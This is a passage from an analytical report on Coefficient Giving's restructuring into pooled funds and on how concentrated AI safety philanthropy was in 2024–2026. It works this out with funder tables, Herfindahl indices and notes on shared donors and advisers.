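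Outside donors can give in two ways. Those who want to approve each grant can ask for a custom list of recommendations, reject any of them and exclude whole categories. The staff can share an institute's proposal with these donors only if the institute has agreed. When Open Philanthropy wrote its call for proposals, more than 20 other philanthropists were interested in its AI recommendations, but as a group they turned down most of them. Most of these philanthropists also had other advisers.

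The second route is to pay into the AI fund and let the staff choose the grants. The money then probably goes to Coefficient Giving Advisors, as with the earlier pooled funds, though neither the announcement nor the governance page confirms this for AI. As a public charity, Coefficient Giving Advisors has legal control over the money it receives, so its board would have the final say over the grant. *Our Structure* names the members of the other two boards but not of this one. To find out who is legally responsible for the pooled money, a donor would have to look at the charity's annual tax return, where US charities must list their directors.

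The staff set the fund's strategy. Berger sets the organization's direction, oversees its grants and leads its work with outside donors, according to an author's note to his *Four Lessons From $4 Billion in Impact-focused Giving*. Below him, a division for global catastrophic risks covers the AI and biosecurity funds, according to *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI* (2026). Berger wrote in his March 2026 letter that the organization had no single theory of how to make AI go well and was backing a range of approaches. Tuna has described letting the people with the deepest understanding set direction, even when she found the result less intuitive.

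It is less clear who must approve a single AI grant. Under the old 50/40/10 rule, Tuna and Karnofsky had to be at least able to imagine agreeing with most of a program officer's grants. Coefficient Giving has not published a current equivalent on its governance page. In 2025 the technical AI safety team got a different approval process for its large call for proposals so that it could move faster, and Coefficient Giving reported that other teams were considering something similar. It did not describe the new process or say whether Tuna and Moskovitz had a part in it.

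### Whether a donor can exclude a category

Good Ventures has excluded categories of work from its own giving, and any donor can avoid funding other causes by giving only to the AI fund. Coefficient Giving's announcement does not state whether donors to that fund can also exclude types of work within it, such as lobbying or work on digital minds.

The answer may matter less than it seems, as long as the staff track each donor's money separately. Suppose the fund has $80 million from Good Ventures and $20 million from other donors. The staff want to spend $15 million on policy work that Good Ventures will not support. They can pay for it with the other donors' money, use Good Ventures' money for other grants, and still fund everything they wanted. Good Ventures' refusal would change the fund's choices only if the staff wanted to spend more than $20 million on that work.

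A small donor's conditions would have even less effect. If someone gives $1 million and rules out lobbying, the staff can spend it on research that another donor would have funded and use that donor's $1 million for lobbying. The fund then supports the same work it would have supported without the condition.

If the staff instead pool the money, so that every grant includes some from each donor, one large donor's objection can block a grant. Separate accounting avoids this but might not satisfy Moskovitz. He complained in 2024 that people held him responsible for grants regardless of the legal arrangements, and someone who dislikes a grant from the AI fund may not ask whose money paid for it.

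### How the AI fund fits the earlier advice on policy

On 2 October 2025 the organization wrote that its work with other AI safety donors typically meant advising them on their independent giving "rather than creating centralized pooled funds". Less than seven weeks later it announced that all its programs, including the one for AI, would become funds that sought to pool money. It had also argued in October that a conservative policy group benefits from having recognizably conservative donors, and that argument still applied under the new name.

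The two positions are consistent if donors use the AI fund for some grants and advised giving for others. In its November announcement, Coefficient Giving kept the custom lists for donors who want to make their own decisions and for areas where having a variety of funders is especially important. AI policy is the clearest example of such an area, while technical research is better suited to pooled money.

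"Fund" therefore has a looser meaning for AI than for lead. Partners in the lead fund committed money to a shared pool, which one team spent. Navigating Transformative AI is a team with a strategy, and it can draw on Good Ventures, donors who pay into the fund, and donors who decide for themselves where their money goes. It would be hard to tell from a large fund total how many donors had contributed or how much choice they had kept.

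### What stayed the same

Coefficient Giving still chooses causes the way Open Philanthropy did, by looking for problems that affect many individuals or affect them deeply, that get little money from others, and that grants can help solve. It also kept its relationship with effective altruism and planned to continue everything that Good Ventures had been funding.

The staff changed during 2025, but for other reasons. Almost all the senior leaders were new to their roles, and three long-serving AI strategy researchers left: Ajeya Cotra, Joe Carlsmith and Tom Davidson. Berger regretted losing them but was glad organizations such as METR and Forethought could now do this kind of work. He also wanted more researchers who could turn such work into grant plans. Outside organizations were thus taking over some of the thinking that had guided Open Philanthropy's AI grants, though its staff would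 still decide how to use it.

Good Ventures remained the largest partner by far, and the organization wrote that it planned to expand the partnership rather than replace it. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, September 2026) reported that Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune had supplied most of the $7 billion the organization had given away.

### Reactions

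In the press release from Coefficient Giving (2025), Bill Gates praised the change and said it could bring other donors into neglected areas. His foundation knew the organization well but was not neutral, because it was a partner in the lead-exposure fund and had been a winner in Open Philanthropy's $150 million program for funding other grantmakers in 2022. GiveWell was grateful that Coefficient Giving renewed and increased its support for 2026, but its statement did not assess the new structure.

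Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum mostly discussed the name. Several found it clever but clunky, and one doubted that many people know what a coefficient is. Another thought that effective altruist organizations changed their names far too often, which costs money and confuses people. Others replied that an organization seeking a few very rich donors did not need a name with broad appeal. According to Scene Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, the blog Astral Codex Ten joked that since the Jewish philosopher Maimonides praised anonymous charity, it must also be praiseworthy to spend $5 billion on building a reputation and then change your name.

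The political theorist Rob Reich, a longtime critic of large-scale philanthropy, made a more substantial case for the multi-donor model in a July 2026 debate with Berger, published in Asterisk as *What should we do about all this AI money?* He argued that rich people in Silicon Valley want to give effectively, spend their money within their lifetimes and avoid hiring a large staff, but can usually manage only two of these. They could do all three by giving through an organization such as Coefficient Giving, whose staff they would share, and Reich hoped it would attract many such donors.

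But Reich also sees large-scale giving as a way of using private wealth to gain public influence, and thinks people in a democracy should scrutinize it like any other form of power. Berger replied that he saw such giving as an extension of ordinary personal giving, and that Reich demanded too much public justification for it. He added that governments and markets neglect many people, such as those who would benefit from a malaria vaccine but cannot vote in American elections. Reich accepted that donors want to act on their own moral views, but asked why this should entitle them to tax subsidies and limited accountability.

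Reich's two arguments are in tension when applied to the AI fund. As more donors pay into the fund instead of hiring their own staff, its existing staff control more money. Berger expected this effect to be limited. He guessed that the holders of the new AI fortunes would defer to organizations like his "well under 50 percent" of the time, partly because about half the money belonged to the OpenAI Foundation, which would make its own decisions.

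## How concentrated AI safety funding was, in numbers

In December 2024, Todd estimated that Good Ventures provided more than half of philanthropic AI safety funding and that many of its grantees got 80 percent of their money from it. Funders have since released enough figures to check the field-wide estimate and follow the change through 2026.

The two estimates are compatible because a typical organization supported by Good Ventures can depend on it more heavily than the field as a whole does. Suppose a field receives $100 million a year, including $60 million from Good Ventures, and Good Ventures provides 80 percent of the income of every organization it supports. Those organizations receive $75 million in total, with $60 million from Good Ventures and $15 million from other donors. The remaining $25 million goes to organizations that get nothing from Good Ventures.

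### How to measure concentration

The simplest measure is the largest funder's share of the money. The top-three share adds the second and third largest funders. Neither measure changes if the rest of the money comes from two hundred funders instead of two, so economists also use the Herfindahl index, the sum of every funder's squared share:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first funder's share as a fraction of the total, s₂ is the second's, and so on. The index is 1 when one funder gives everything, and it approaches 0 when very many funders give equal amounts. It is also the probability that two dollars drawn at random came from the same funder. Under the US government's 2023 merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated when the index is above 0.18.

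Dividing 1 by the index gives the "effective number" of funders, the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same index. If four funders each give a quarter of the money, the index is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 and the effective number is 4. If one gives 70 percent and the other three give 10 percent each, the index is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52 and the effective number is 1.9, so the field is about as concentrated as one with two equal funders.

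The largest funder's share limits how high the effective number can go, because the index cannot be lower than the square of that share. If one funder gives 72 percent, the effective number stays below 1.93 even if a thousand small donors give the rest. Todd's estimate that the largest share is more than half implies that the field has fewer than 4 effective funders. An organization that gets 80 percent of its income from one donor has fewer than 1.6 effective funders.

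### From 2024 to 2025

Nobody published a complete list of AI safety funders for 2024, but figures are available for four of them for both 2024 and 2025. Coefficient Giving reported its own commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. Figures for the other three come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated list of funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's totals cover the whole year, which is presumably why its 2024 figure is higher than the $19 million Todd reported for one round.

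| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | $168 million | $351 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $41 million | $35 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | About $30 million or less | Over $60 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $5–6 million | $1.2 million |
| Largest funder's share of the four | About 69% | About 78% |
| Effective number of funders | 1.9 | 1.6 |

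Among these four funders, concentration rose in 2025. Open Philanthropy and Longview both doubled their giving, but Open Philanthropy started from a much higher level, and giving by the other two fell.

The table omits four funders that have no separate totals for 2024: Macroscopic, Schmidt Sciences, Manifund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Together they gave about $61 million in 2025, and including that money lowers the largest funder's share for that year to 69 percent. The 2024 share is also 69 percent if the four gave nothing that year, but at least one of them, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been making grants since September 2023. If the four gave $50 million in 2024, for example, Open Philanthropy's share was 57 percent. The field therefore probably became more dependent on its largest funder during the year of the renaming, even though Open Philanthropy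 was recruiting other donors.

The exact level in 2024 is harder to establish. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving put climate philanthropy at $9 billion to $15 billion, about 20 times the AI safety total, which implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety in 2024. If so, $168 million was only 22 to 37 percent of the total, which contradicts Todd's estimate. The climate comparison most likely used a broader definition of AI safety, perhaps one with more policy work. Other counts are narrower, such as a LessWrong overview, quoted by Longterm Wiki, that put Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending in 2023 at only about $46 million. Dividing a figure from one count by a total from another would give a meaningless share.

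### The 2025 figures in full

Manifund's bulletin covers more funders than the 2024 data do. The figures below are as of 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars. Manifund describes them as often "best guesses based on public info".

| Funder | Description | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mostly Good Ventures' money | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
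| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors, with its own funds | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that makes grants and investments | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | UK nonprofit that pools money from over a dozen donors | Unknown | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Organizes grant rounds for Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Distributes several donors' money | 0 | 45 |
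| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent grants | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organization that also makes small grants | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Backed by the German investor Jan Beckers | Unknown | 10 |
| Manifund | Platform for public funding proposals | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 4 |
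| Total | | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient Giving gave $409 million in 2025, 72 percent of the year's total. Together with Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, it gave 89 percent. The Herfindahl index, a measure of concentration, was 0.54, three times the merger guidelines' threshold for a highly concentrated market. Coefficient Giving's share alone accounted for 0.52 of that. The effective number of funders, meaning the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same index, was about 1.8. The other seven funders with money in the table had little effect on the index.

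The smallest entries are among the least certain. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund publishes no annual totals, so its $15 million is an estimate. Coefficient Giving's share would be 74 percent if that fund gave nothing and 70 percent if it gave $30 million. The Long-Term Future Fund's figure is well below its earlier $5 million to $6 million a year, but two EA Funds records both show 20 grants worth $1,156,340.

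Missing funders could change Coefficient Giving's share a little more. Astralis raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months, but Manifund has no figure for how much of that was in 2025. Manifund also leaves the Future of Life Institute, which lists about $7 million in grants for that year, out of the table. If Astralis gave $20 million in 2025, including both funders would lower Coefficient Giving's share to 69 percent.

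### The forecasts for 2026

If Manifund's forecasts are right, Coefficient Giving's share would fall to 54 percent in 2026 and the top-three share to 78 percent. The index would drop to 0.33, and the effective number would rise to 3.0. Coefficient Giving would more than double its giving, but the other funders together would increase theirs more than fivefold, from $157 million to $852 million.

The OpenAI Foundation accounts for a little under half of the fall in Coefficient Giving's share. Without its $250 million, Coefficient Giving would have 62 percent of the total and the effective number would be 2.4. In June 2026 the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, its program to help society withstand AI's risks. By November it had not published a list of the grants, so outsiders could not check how much of the money went to work other funders would call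 AI safety.

Other forecasts have been wrong by large amounts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its main 2026 round to distribute $14 million to $28 million and then recommended about $63 million. Lightcone Commons expected $15 million to $25 million in its first round and later raised this to about $45 million. Longview's $200 million figure comes from a recruitment page it has since taken down. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found no sign that this had happened and did not include it.

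A more cautious calculation uses only what the other funders had reported by November, and uses 2025 giving for those without a 2026 figure. The reported amounts include about $63 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $45 million from Lightcone Commons, $60 million from Astralis, and $16 million from BlueDot and Manifund. Adding $130 million from the OpenAI Foundation and the $115 million carried over from 2025 brings the other funders' total to about $429 million. If Coefficient Giving still gives $1 billion, its share is 70 percent, almost the same as in 2025.

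That comparison is unfair to the other funders because it accepts Coefficient Giving's forecast and rejects theirs. By autumn, Coefficient Giving had listed about $287 million in 2026 grants in the relevant parts of its public database and had announced at least $240 million more that the database omitted. Using this $527 million instead of $1 billion lowers its share to 55 percent. Concentration probably fell in 2026, but a large fall depends on money that several funders had not yet accounted for.

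Coefficient Giving's $1 billion figure also needs checking, because sources differ on what it covers. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads its AI governance and policy team, gave the estimate in May 2026 in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. There it covered AI grants from Good Ventures alone, with more to come from other donors. Coefficient Giving's job notice from the same year, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, used a similar figure, around $1 billion, for AI and biosecurity combined. By September, Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety and had separately given over $150 million to biosecurity.

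Berger's estimate for the whole organization is lower than these figures suggest. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, he said Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to charities GiveWell recommends. That leaves roughly $1 billion for AI safety and everything else, including biosecurity, animal welfare and economic growth. The estimates may differ because one counts commitments and the other counts payments. If only $700 million goes to AI safety, Coefficient Giving's share in Manifund's table falls to 45 percent and the effective number rises to 3.9.

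The July 2026 forum post *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* argued for splitting such a large funder. It called a single dominant funder "a single point of failure" and argued that people who think independently in different organizations are more likely to hedge well than the same people in one office. Under Manifund's forecasts, replacing Coefficient Giving with two independent funders of $500 million each would raise the effective number of funders from 3.0 to 5.4. This would be about twice the increase that Manifund's figures imply for 2025 to 2026, and it would require no additional money.

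### The pool outside Coefficient Giving

An organization that could not get money from Coefficient Giving in 2025 had to rely on the other $157 million, or 28 percent of the total. That is close to Todd's earlier guess that excluded groups could reach about 25 percent of philanthropic capital. Among the remaining funders, the index was 0.25 and the effective number of funders was 4.1. Longview, the largest of them, gave 38 percent of the $157 million.

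A group that Coefficient Giving rejected lost access to 72 percent of the field's money. The effective number of funders in the remaining pool was more than twice that of the whole field, and a group that Longview also rejected could still apply for most of that pool. The pool outside Coefficient Giving is forecast to grow to $852 million in 2026, and its effective number of funders to 5.5.

Much of this money is hard to apply for. The OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety projects, and Macroscopic does not respond to most proposals. Schmidt Sciences concentrates on academic research and accepts proposals only during open calls. In Manifund's table, only six funders outside Coefficient Giving take general applications: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, the GTR fund, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund. Together they expect to give about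 $142 million in 2026, or 17 percent of the total from funders outside Coefficient Giving. A new organization without contacts at the larger funders would have to start with these six, some of which make only small grants.

Organizations that Coefficient Giving supports also want money from other funders. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post asked why several well-regarded groups still had funding gaps when Coefficient Giving had so much to spend. Muehlhauser replied that some were trying to diversify their funding and that "non-CG money is scarcer than CG money". He said other groups could use more money productively, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's funding bar, or were waiting because its staff had no time to investigate.

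### Sources, advisers and double counting

Manifund's table mixes organizations that supply money with organizations that advise on it. Longview moves most of its money by recommending grants to several donors, while Coefficient Giving's row is mainly Good Ventures' money. A measure of how concentrated the sources are should therefore split Longview's $60 million among its donors, but this would barely change the result. If 20 donors each gave $3 million through Longview, the effective number for 2025 would rise from 1.85 to 1.89.

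Adviser concentration is higher than the table shows, because Coefficient Giving's row omits most of the grants it recommends to outside donors. Adding roughly $40 million for 2025, the amount implied by its hiring plans, raises its share to 74 percent. Adding $300 million to the 2026 forecasts would put its share at 60 percent and reduce the effective number to 2.5. Some of this money may already be counted under other funders, so the increase could be smaller.

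Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving has the equivalent of 75 full-time staff on AI safety, out of about 140 at the thirteen funders. That is 54 percent, the same as its expected share of the money in 2026. The staff count understates how many people influence grants at the other funders, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons rely on part-time evaluators. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also gives about 40 people budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each for approving faster grants.

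Money can appear in the table twice when one funder gives to another. Coefficient Giving made a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot in 2025, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund. Removing BlueDot and Manifund from the 2026 table would raise Coefficient Giving's share by less than a percentage point. Moskovitz contributed $29 million to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. Counting that with Good Ventures' money would raise Coefficient Giving's share from 54 to 56 percent.

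### Missing grants and grants that last several years

Coefficient Giving's database is incomplete and understates the organization's giving. By autumn 2026, it listed 75 grants from the AI fund for that year, worth $240.6 million. It omitted three grants that together were worth about as much: $160 million for Resolution, a new research organization; more than $70 million for the research lab Redwood Research; and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is establishing.

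Recent figures also change as funders add and reclassify grants. The 2025 total for Coefficient Giving's Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks in September 2026. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* thought the 2025 data were too sensitive to reporting dates to support conclusions about trends. That $12 million revision changed Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding by less than one percentage point, so it matters much less than an unrecorded grant of $160 million.

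A single commitment can also cover several years of spending. Coefficient Giving approved $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The corresponding entry for October 2026 in Epoch AI's *Funders* appears to be $22.7 million, one-third of the total. Counting the whole commitment in 2026 would overstate what Epoch can spend that year and understate Coefficient Giving's support in the next two.

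Counting multi-year grants in full in the year they are committed can exaggerate the largest funder's share while its commitments are growing quickly. If all of Coefficient Giving's grants were spread evenly over three years, its commitments of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and $1 billion in 2026 would pay out about $506 million in 2026. Other funders also make multi-year grants, so their figures would need the same adjustment, but funders do not publish enough payment schedules to calculate it.

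### What counts as AI safety

Manifund calculated Coefficient Giving's 2025 total of $409 million by adding $324 million from its AI fund and $85 million from its Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund. Some of the second fund's grants, such as those to the effective altruism community, arguably do not belong in the total. Counting only the AI fund lowers Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding to 67 percent.

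Including policy grants could raise Coefficient Giving's share. The organization described its $351 million in 2025 as technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, without mentioning policy. According to its 2026 job notice, its AI governance and policy team directed over $140 million in 2025. If none of this was part of the $351 million, the organization gave at least $491 million to AI safety, or 76 percent of the total. The two figures may overlap, since some governance grants also pay for security work or training.

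The other funders' figures have similar problems. Macroscopic's expected $100 million covers all its focus areas, including animal welfare, and some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants go to problems other than AI. Removing this money would make Coefficient Giving's share larger.

| Year | Assumption | Coefficient Giving's share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Manifund's figures | 72% | 1.8 |
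| 2025 | Only grants from the AI fund | 67% | 2.1 |
| 2025 | $351 million plus $140 million for governance | 76% | 1.7 |
| 2025 | $40 million in advised outside donations added | 74% | 1.8 |
| 2026 | Manifund's forecasts | 54% | 3.0 |
| 2026 | No AI safety money from the OpenAI Foundation | 62% | 2.4 |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving gives $700 million | 45% | 3.9 |
| 2026 | $300 million in advised outside donations added | 60% | 2.5 |
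| 2026 | Other funders give only what they have reported or repeat 2025 | 70% | 2.0 |

Coefficient Giving gave at least two-thirds of the money in 2025 under every assumption in the table. The range for 2026 is much wider, but even at the low end, 45 percent, it would be well ahead of any other funder.

These totals exclude most government and company money. The Alignment Project, which the UK government's AI Security Institute set up, had £27 million in total when it announced its first 60 grants, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Its backers include AI companies and philanthropic funders, so adding the whole sum to Manifund's table would count some money twice. The chipmaker NVIDIA has committed computing power worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Counting a fifth of that, $50 million,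 in 2026 would lower Coefficient Giving's share by between one and two percentage points. Including AI companies' spending on their own safety research could change the total much more, but independent nonprofits usually cannot apply for that money.

### Two larger datasets

Manifund also runs *Trace*, a much larger database of individual grants. At its launch in August 2026, it listed $2.8 billion in grants from more than 700 funders, according to *Announcing Trace*. By November it listed over 4,900 grants, worth $3.5 billion, from more than 800 funders. The database is most useful for looking up who has supported a particular organization, and when. Someone with enough time could use it to calculate an effective number of funders for each grantee and test Todd's claim about 80 percent.

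Manifund's database is less suitable for calculating Coefficient Giving's share of the whole field. Manifund imported Coefficient Giving's grants for animal welfare and other causes, but did not try to cover other funders in those causes equally well. Dividing Coefficient Giving's total by the database's total would therefore exaggerate its share of AI safety funding. Filtering by cause helps, but AI assigned most of the cause labels, and Manifund warns that they may be wrong. The database also contains rough estimates for funders that do not report their giving. For example, it had $47 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, but specific grants made up only 9 percent of this.

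Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a technology researcher and critic of the groups that warn about AI catastrophes, has mapped their funding. According to Fortune (2025), she traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors that included Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried. David Sacks, then advising the White House on AI, cited her work as evidence that the public's distrust of AI was manufactured. Her map covers who funded AI safety organizations, but it does not measure how much those organizations changed public opinion.

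A later version of the map attributes just over $2 billion of a $2.879 billion total, or about 71 percent, to Coefficient Giving. That share is close to the 72 percent in Manifund's 2025 figures, but partly by coincidence. Weiss-Blatt's total combines money from past years with money that funders expected to give, while Manifund's figures cover only giving in 2025.

Including projected money can change such a total considerably. If $1 billion of Coefficient Giving's part were a projection and all the other money had already gone out, removing the projection would leave Coefficient Giving with about $1.04 billion of the $1.88 billion total, or 55 percent. Including past grants, such as the FTX Future Fund's from 2022, makes the field's funding look more varied than it was for an organization that needed a grant in 2025.

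### One grant of up to $160 million

Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is its largest ever for AI safety. Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving, does mathematical and experimental research on how to make AI systems reliably follow human intentions. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. The grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation.

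The full grant is slightly larger than the combined $157 million that all the other funders in Manifund's table gave in 2025. Even the guaranteed part is more than Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave together that year. No other funder in the table could have made such a grant in 2025. On the 2026 forecasts, only the OpenAI Foundation and Longview could, and each would have to commit most of its annual budget.

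One grant of this size can noticeably change the field's concentration. If a new funder had paid the $160 million for Resolution instead, Coefficient Giving's share in 2026 would be 45 percent rather than 54 percent, and the effective number would rise from 3.0 to 4.0. This assumes that Coefficient Giving's forecast of $1 billion includes the full $160 million. A hundred new donors who gave $100,000 each would add only $10 million and barely change either measure.

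Resolution's effective number of funders starts at 1, because Coefficient Giving is its only funder. It wants to raise larger sums from several sources once it has results. It also plans to use a small part of the guaranteed money for grants to other alignment researchers. They will have one more organization to apply to, but the money will still come from Coefficient Giving.

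## Whether the other funders were independent

A nonprofit with grants from three funders can still lose most of its income through one decision if two of the funders get their money from the same donor or follow the same adviser. A fall in an AI company's share price can do the same if two of the funders hold shares in that company. All of these links existed among AI safety funders in 2026, although they involved very different amounts of money.

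### Money from the same donor

Tuna and Moskovitz's money had already reached other grantmakers, such as the Long-Term Future Fund and BlueDot. In 2026 Moskovitz also gave through two funders that accept applications from groups Coefficient Giving has rejected. One was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where he gave $29 million, about 46 percent of the main round.

The other was Lightcone Commons, the platform Habryka launched that July. The announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, gave a tentative list of donors for the first round.

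| Donor | Expected contribution |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if other donors gave $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5 million |
| Two anonymous donors | More than $3 million and more than $2 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $2 million |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | About $2 million |
| Two other individuals | About $300,000 together |

Moskovitz gave about a fifth of the money on this list. The other donors gave roughly $9.3 million, slightly less than Tallinn required, so Moskovitz's contribution may have helped to secure Tallinn's. The round was also a little less varied than it looks from the list, because Caleb Parikh ran both the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and was one of the platform's evaluators.

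The first round later grew to about $45 million. If Moskovitz still gave $5 million, he supplied about $34 million of the $109 million that the two funders expected to give in 2026, or just under a third. This barely changes Coefficient Giving's share of the whole field, but it matters to an organization that sees these two funders as its alternative to Good Ventures.

Moskovitz kept control of his money on the platform. Each donor ranks projects, or evaluators whose choices they want to follow, and no donor can block another's grant. When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. If Tallinn has $10 million and Moskovitz has $5 million, and both want a project to receive $150,000, Tallinn pays $100,000 and Moskovitz pays $50,000. If Tallinn wants it to receive $200,000, he pays the last $50,000 alone.

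This arrangement can help groups that Moskovitz does not want to support. In the example, his $50,000 saves Tallinn $50,000, which Tallinn can spend on a rationality project that Good Ventures would refuse to fund. Two years after Moskovitz distanced himself from the rationality community, he was contributing to a platform run by one of its best-known members, though the rules let him choose which grants his money funded.

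One reader of the announcement pointed out that a charity might use a Coefficient Giving grant to "match" money that Moskovitz gave through the platform, in which case Moskovitz would be matching himself. Habryka said evaluators should give matching offers no special treatment and judge whether they made a grant more cost-effective.

Tallinn's giving has also appeared under more than one name. In an earlier round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund reported $21.29 million in expected grants. Lightspeed Grants, Habryka's earlier project, had recommended $9.62 million of that total, and Tallinn asked the fund to include that amount in the announcement. Adding the two programs' totals would count that money twice.

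Other overlaps are smaller or involve money from AI companies. Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give to charity, granted $562,000 to Longview's American arm in 2025, according to Kindora, a database of grantmakers. That is less than 1 percent of what Longview directed that year. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's money, about a fifth of the total, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund also contributed.

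### Advice from the same few organizations

Shared advice affects much more money. Coefficient Giving and Longview directed 83 percent of the 2025 total, according to Manifund's figures, and are forecast to direct 65 percent in 2026.

Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios* describes a private donor who selects AI safety and farm animal grants one at a time from Coefficient's recommendations. Good Ventures cannot veto this donor's grants, but both funders depend on the same Coefficient staff to notice good projects.

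When donors follow the same adviser, one mistake can leave a good project without funding from any of them. If an adviser has a 30 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, there is a 30 percent chance that three donors who share that adviser all reject it. If the three have separate advisers with the same error rate who make mistakes independently, the chance falls to 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent.

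Separate advisers also make it easier for bad projects to find money. If each of the three advisers has a 10 percent chance of mistakenly approving a harmful project, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single adviser. More independent judgment is therefore more valuable where the main danger is neglecting good work than where one careless grant could do serious damage.

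AI safety advisers don't make mistakes independently, because they read much of the same research and often know each other. They also recruit from one another. Berger told Smith that the OpenAI Foundation had hired his colleague Jacob Trefethen to lead its work on using AI to prevent and treat disease, and that the two organizations compared notes. Fortune (2025) reported that Karnofsky, who had helped found Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, one of its seven founders and a likely major donor.

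Smith described Coefficient Giving as a favorite of Anthropic's executives. Berger replied that it was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and had less of a personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI than the companies did. These connections make it likely that many new donors will start with similar ideas about which organizations deserve money, though they do not prove that anyone's grants follow Anthropic's wishes.

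### Whether grantmakers are scarcer than money

In May 2026 Coefficient Giving's AI teams argued that the field was short of grantmakers rather than capital. Dozens of philanthropists, they wrote, hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years, but very few people could find projects, check them and recruit founders for new ones. They expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. Without that person, they thought, most of the money would go unspent for another year.

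The claim appeared in a recruitment notice, so the organization hiring had a reason to emphasize the shortage. But it had also closed an open call for proposals, partly because it needed the staff for other work. If Coefficient Giving's roughly 75 AI safety staff direct $1 billion in 2026, they will direct an average of more than $13 million each, counting those who do not investigate grants.

The commenter who asked Muehlhauser about well-regarded groups with funding gaps had been an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He thought five such groups could each use another $10 million. The fund's part-time evaluators spend a month or two choosing such groups and then distribute millions of dollars. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that the fund should stop if it doesn't.

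Muehlhauser answered that reviewing applications takes much less time than the work his team mainly wanted new staff to do, which was to find important problems that nobody was working on, design a project and persuade someone to lead it. He also had doubts about some of the fund's grantees because of specific information he had, and wondered whether evaluators with more time would have made the same choices.

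Evidence from the fund supports both sides. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter and has been an evaluator there four times, described the 2026 round in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*. The evaluators were expected to spend 30 hours on more than 200 applications, or at most about nine minutes on each. Mowshowitz often worked much longer and still felt short of time. But he thought the round had better projects than earlier ones, and he would happily have given his choices far more money than the fund had.

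Either money or grantmakers can therefore be scarce, depending on which organization is applying. A group that Coefficient Giving likes may wait because nobody has time to investigate its plans, and hiring more people at Coefficient Giving helps with that. It may not help a group that Coefficient Giving refuses, which may have a plan that several evaluators admire but not enough donors to pay for it.

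The shortage also pushes new donors toward the same advisers. A newly rich software engineer with $20 million to give away will have trouble hiring an experienced AI safety grantmaker, but can much more easily ask Coefficient Giving or Longview for recommendations. One commenter worried that Coefficient Giving would monopolize talented people. It trains some of its grantmakers itself, including recent graduates, but an experienced grantmaker who joins it is no longer available to start a competing fund.

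### The case for one well-informed adviser

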